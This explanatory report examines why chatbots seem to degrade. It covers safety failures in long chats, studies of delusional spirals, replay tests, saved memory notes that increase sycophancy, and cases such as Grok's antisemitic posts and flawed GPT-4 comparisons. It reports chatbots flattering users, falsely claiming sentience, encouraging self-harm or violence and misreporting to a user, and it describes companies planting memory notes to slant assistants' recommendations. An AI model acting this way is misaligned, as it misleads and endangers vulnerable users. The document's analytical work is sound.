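In August 2025, after several reports of people in crisis using ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a chat grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a crisis line at the first sign of suicidal intent, but much later in the same chat it might give an answer that its safeguards forbid.

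A long chat changes only the context, although the word "degrade" could suggest that it wears away the training. The same kind of effect appeared in some models and subjects in the laboratory tests described earlier.

OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this weakness, which makes its statement more credible than a company's claim of success. But OpenAI gave no figures for how long a chat must be before the safeguards fail, or how often they fail.

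### Larger collections of chats

Moore, Anthis and colleagues examined many more transcripts of this kind in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" and "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message.

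The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages. Chats continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may prolong chats, or people already absorbed in a chat may be more likely to turn romantic.

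The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers checked every message that the Gemini model had coded as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and 33% in another.

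The automatic coding was only moderately reliable. It matched the majority of human coders on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages, and people who checked the 133 messages it had marked as violent rejected 51 of them. The Gemini model and the human coders agreed barely more often than expected by chance on the code "the chatbot misrepresents its abilities", which would cover ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks.

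The choice of participants limits the study more severely. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred some others. The researchers also excluded chats that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore shows what harmful chats can contain, but not how common they are. It also cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because it includes no similar users who stayed well. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes also fit chats without delusions.

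A broad sample gives a better estimate of frequency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even at that rate, a service with many millions of users would have many severe cases. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

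This study measured the potential for harm and only occasionally found evidence that harm had occurred. It gives a rate based on 1.5 million conversations, but it examined each one separately, so it could miss a delusion that built up over many chats. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders cannot check. The study of nineteen people used their full chat histories, which provide more detail but no rate.

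### Replaying real chats

Researchers cannot use transcripts alone to separate the effect of a long context from the effect of the person who wrote it. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer by replaying parts of similar chats to other models. They took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users. At each user message, the tested model received the original chat up to that point and wrote one reply, which another model scored. The next test went back to the original transcript, so the new reply never influenced what followed.

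The researchers then added earlier messages from the same chat before some of these stretches. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% without them. The weights were the same in both conditions. Part of the rise may come from the selection of chats, because the baseline also included chats too short to supply 350 earlier messages.

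Extra messages from a troubled chat also contain more bad examples, which could explain the effect even if length itself doesn't matter. In a separate analysis, Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Another 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or companionable behaviour by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or help with harmful acts. Long context therefore seems to worsen some faults but not others, which fits the mixed results from laboratory tests.

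Replaying also has a weakness, because the models had to continue from bad replies that another chatbot, mostly GPT-4o, had written. A model that had handled the whole chat itself might never have given such replies. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad history more than how likely it is to create one.

### What the companies changed

Microsoft responded by shortening chats, while OpenAI kept long chats and tried to make the model safer in them. OpenAI already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and in October 2025 it updated how GPT-5 handles distress. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

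Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic chats, and noted the company's warning that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. An apparent improvement in later tests could therefore come from a new method of counting.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced training that helps ChatGPT recognise danger emerging over a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The service keeps them for a limited time and uses them only in serious cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long chats improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It also reports that, across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm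 and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI measured these gains on tests it designed to be difficult, and it does not publish the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could take the share of safe replies from 40% to 60%, leaving two in five unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

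Evidence from outside OpenAI also points to improvement. In the replay test, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But GPT-5.4 still gave delusional replies more often as the context grew.

Newer chatbots do not necessarily handle long, troubled chats better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic or companionable attachment in 27.0% of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4o.

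### How a saved note enters the next chat

Starting a new chat removes the old conversation, but not the notes that the service saved from it. A memory system extracts short notes from a chat, selects some or all of them when the user returns, and inserts them into the new context. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can save notes at each turn of a chat, while Claude does so at the end of a session. In a new chat, many services place all the notes before the user's first message.

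In the notation of the introduction, the probabilities of the next reply are

π_θ(· | M, q)

where θ stands for the weights, M for the saved notes and q for the user's new message. A note changes M and leaves θ alone. If the user deletes it, and nothing else has changed, the model receives exactly the input it would have received if the service had never saved the note. Its replies then have exactly their earlier probabilities. No similar deletion works on a weight update, because training spreads the effect of one example over many weights that other examples also changed.

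Deletion can fail if the information survives in an old chat or another source. The first note may also have influenced replies that led to new notes, which the user would have to delete too.

### Whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic

A saved note can affect a later answer even when the user's beliefs should not matter. If a note records that a user thinks all pension funds are a fraud, and the user later asks for a neutral comparison of ways to save for retirement, the chatbot may slant its answer to suit that belief. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people. User profiles like those that memory systems produce were associated with the largest increases in agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

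Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 artificial cases, each with a set of notes and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the cases. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. Switching off the notes reduced failures substantially, which shows the notes caused many of the failures.

The failure rates are high partly by design. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also worked on other models. Each model answered every question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. If q is the chance of a bad answer to a particular question, the chance of at least one in three is

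1 − (1 − q)³

Given GPT-5.2's 59%, its average share of bad answers must be between 26% and 59%. It is 26% if every question is equally likely to get a bad answer, and 59% if the model always fails on some questions and never on the rest. For the median model, the range is 69% to 97%. Even the lower figures are high, but they come from unusually difficult cases, not everyday use.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of notes from the effect of the conversation that produced them. In the test, a user expresses a misconception and an assistant responds over several turns. A model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject, with either the whole chat in its context or only the notes that a commercial memory system extracted from the chat. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to one that matched the user's misconception.

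| What GPT-5.2 received before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, a few notes did far more damage than the full conversation, although Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens. Bensal and colleagues attribute this to how the notes are extracted. The full chat includes the assistant's objections alongside the user's mistake. A memory system that saves only what the user believes drops those objections, so the next chat begins with the mistake presented as a fact about the user.

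Variations on the experiment support this explanation. When the assistant in the earlier chat was critical instead of supportive, Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0 seems to have kept little of what the assistant wrote. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, because the user's words now contained the correction.

Notes can also improve answers, because they push the model toward whatever the user believed, whether it was true or false. When the user in the earlier chat was right and the model was wrong without notes, adding the notes corrected the model's answer in 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas and about 40% of the science questions.

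The effect on science and medicine was small, so these results do not show that memory makes chatbots widely inaccurate. The moral questions had two options, and the "correct" one was the action that most people had judged acceptable. In some of the switches, the model may have treated the user's stated moral view as relevant to the answer. The three memory systems are also separate commercial products, and those built into ChatGPT or Claude may extract notes differently.

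Filtering stored notes reduces sycophancy but can also withhold notes the chatbot needs. Pulipaka and colleagues' strictest filter, which supplied only notes that closely resembled the user's question, cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But it raised failures on questions that needed a note from 20% to 97%, making memory almost useless. Bensal and colleagues had better results from changing what the system saves. Saving notes that included the assistant's side of the chat, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy without worsening recall of facts.

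Other researchers are testing more selective approaches. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) scores models on whether they ignore notes that should not affect an answer and use those that should. The method in *Memadapter* (2026) substantially reduced sycophancy failures on PersistBench with every memory system tried.

### Notes planted by strangers

In all of these experiments, the notes came from the user. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported attempts to use outside material to place notes in other people's AI assistants, a practice they called AI recommendation poisoning. They found more than 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted assistants to remember them as trustworthy sources and recommend them later.

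Ordinary businesses seeking an advantage over their competitors were responsible, not hackers or trolls. A user might later ask for neutral advice about a product or a medical question and receive a slanted answer. The new chat would show no sign of the earlier material, so the chatbot would seem to the user to have become worse.

A count of attempts does not show how many assistants saved the notes, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that a short note can have a large effect, but they used beliefs attributed to the user, and a model may give less weight to praise for a company. Each note also affects only one account, so a company would have to get its note into the account of each person it wanted to reach.

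### When a chatbot seems to get worse

People who notice a chatbot getting worse often conclude that other users have taught it bad habits. That is true only if the weights changed after those users' messages arrived, the training used the messages, and the same training without them would have produced a better model. An observed decline does not establish any of these conditions. Three well-known cases had other explanations.

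On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler in public replies on the social network X. The episode looked like a repetition of Tay, but in an apology a few days later xAI blamed the software around the model, which had supplied Grok with old instructions for about 16 hours. These told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear causing offence, and when a thread contained extremist posts, Grok echoed them.

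By xAI's account, users influenced Grok only through the context. xAI removed the instructions and did not attribute the fault to training on users' posts. Because the instructions went into every context, the fault could reach many users at once without any change to the weights. xAI did not publish a test of the same posts with and without the instructions.

Claude's replies got worse in August 2025 for less visible reasons. Users complained for weeks, and some suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults in the computers and software that ran it. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third interfered with the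 choice of the next token.

The misdirected requests could easily have made users think the chatbot had learned something about them. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one user could have a run of bad replies while another had none. Users correctly noticed a change but misidentified it. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

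The third case was about whether the model had declined at all. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* When asked whether a number was prime, the March version answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

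The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They tried numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always called those prime as well, while the June version nearly always answered "not prime" whether or not the number was prime. Neither version was working out the answer. On a test with half primes and half non-primes, each would have scored near 50%. The default answer had changed, but the test did not show a loss of mathematical ability.

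The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. The change was still a problem for people whose software relied on the old format. GPT-4 had become less consistent between versions, but the test result is not evidence that it had become less accurate.

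Selecting chats for their bad replies can also make a model seem to have changed when it has not. The researchers in the replay study chose stretches of chat because they contained bad replies, and 86.2% of the original replies in those stretches were delusional by the study's measure. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. Much of this difference would appear even if OpenAI had not repaired the model, because new replies from the same model will usually look better than replies chosen for being bad. Instructions or saved notes missing from the replay may account for some of the rest.

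In a large and careful study, Sharma and colleagues found that among conversations on which Claude users had given feedback, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was particularly marked after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether the new models caused the rise, different people had begun to send feedback, or users had come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

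### Checks that an outsider can run

A user cannot inspect the weights of a commercial chatbot but can remove the other possible causes of a change in its behavior one at a time. The user has to send the same request, word for word, at every step.

| Check | What it removes | What could still cause the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new chat | The earlier conversation | Saved notes, the developer's instructions, the weights, a server fault |
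| Also switch memory and personal instructions off | Notes and preferences from this account | The developer's instructions, the weights, a server fault |
| Use a dated model version through the API | The chatbot's standing instructions and any later change of checkpoint | The weights of that version, a server fault |
| Repeat on another day | Some temporary server faults | The weights of that version, a lasting server fault |

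A dated version is a checkpoint that the developer keeps available under a fixed name so programmers can rely on it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI offered both. If an old version gives good replies and a newer one gives bad replies under the same conditions, the developer has probably changed the model. The comparison does not show whether users' messages, other training data or a deliberate decision caused the change. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, and after that the comparison is possible only with replies saved earlier.

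Testing through the API is a limited check on a chatbot, because the chatbot may run a version of the model that the API doesn't offer and may add searches, filters or other steps. If a fault appears in the chatbot but not through the API, one of these additions is a likely cause.

Repeated samples matter at every step. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply to some request 5% of the time. A user who sends the request 20 times in new chats has a 36% chance of seeing no bad replies, and could wrongly conclude that the fault is gone. The user would need 59 good replies in a row to reject a bad-reply rate of 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

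Large changes are easier to confirm. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from 5% takes about 75 replies from each version, while distinguishing 8% from 5% takes about a thousand. A patient user could collect 75 by hand, and a short program could do it in minutes. The tester should choose the request and the rule for judging replies before seeing any results, and should judge each reply without knowing which version produced it. Otherwise, someone who already believes the chatbot has declined may judge the newer replies more harshly.
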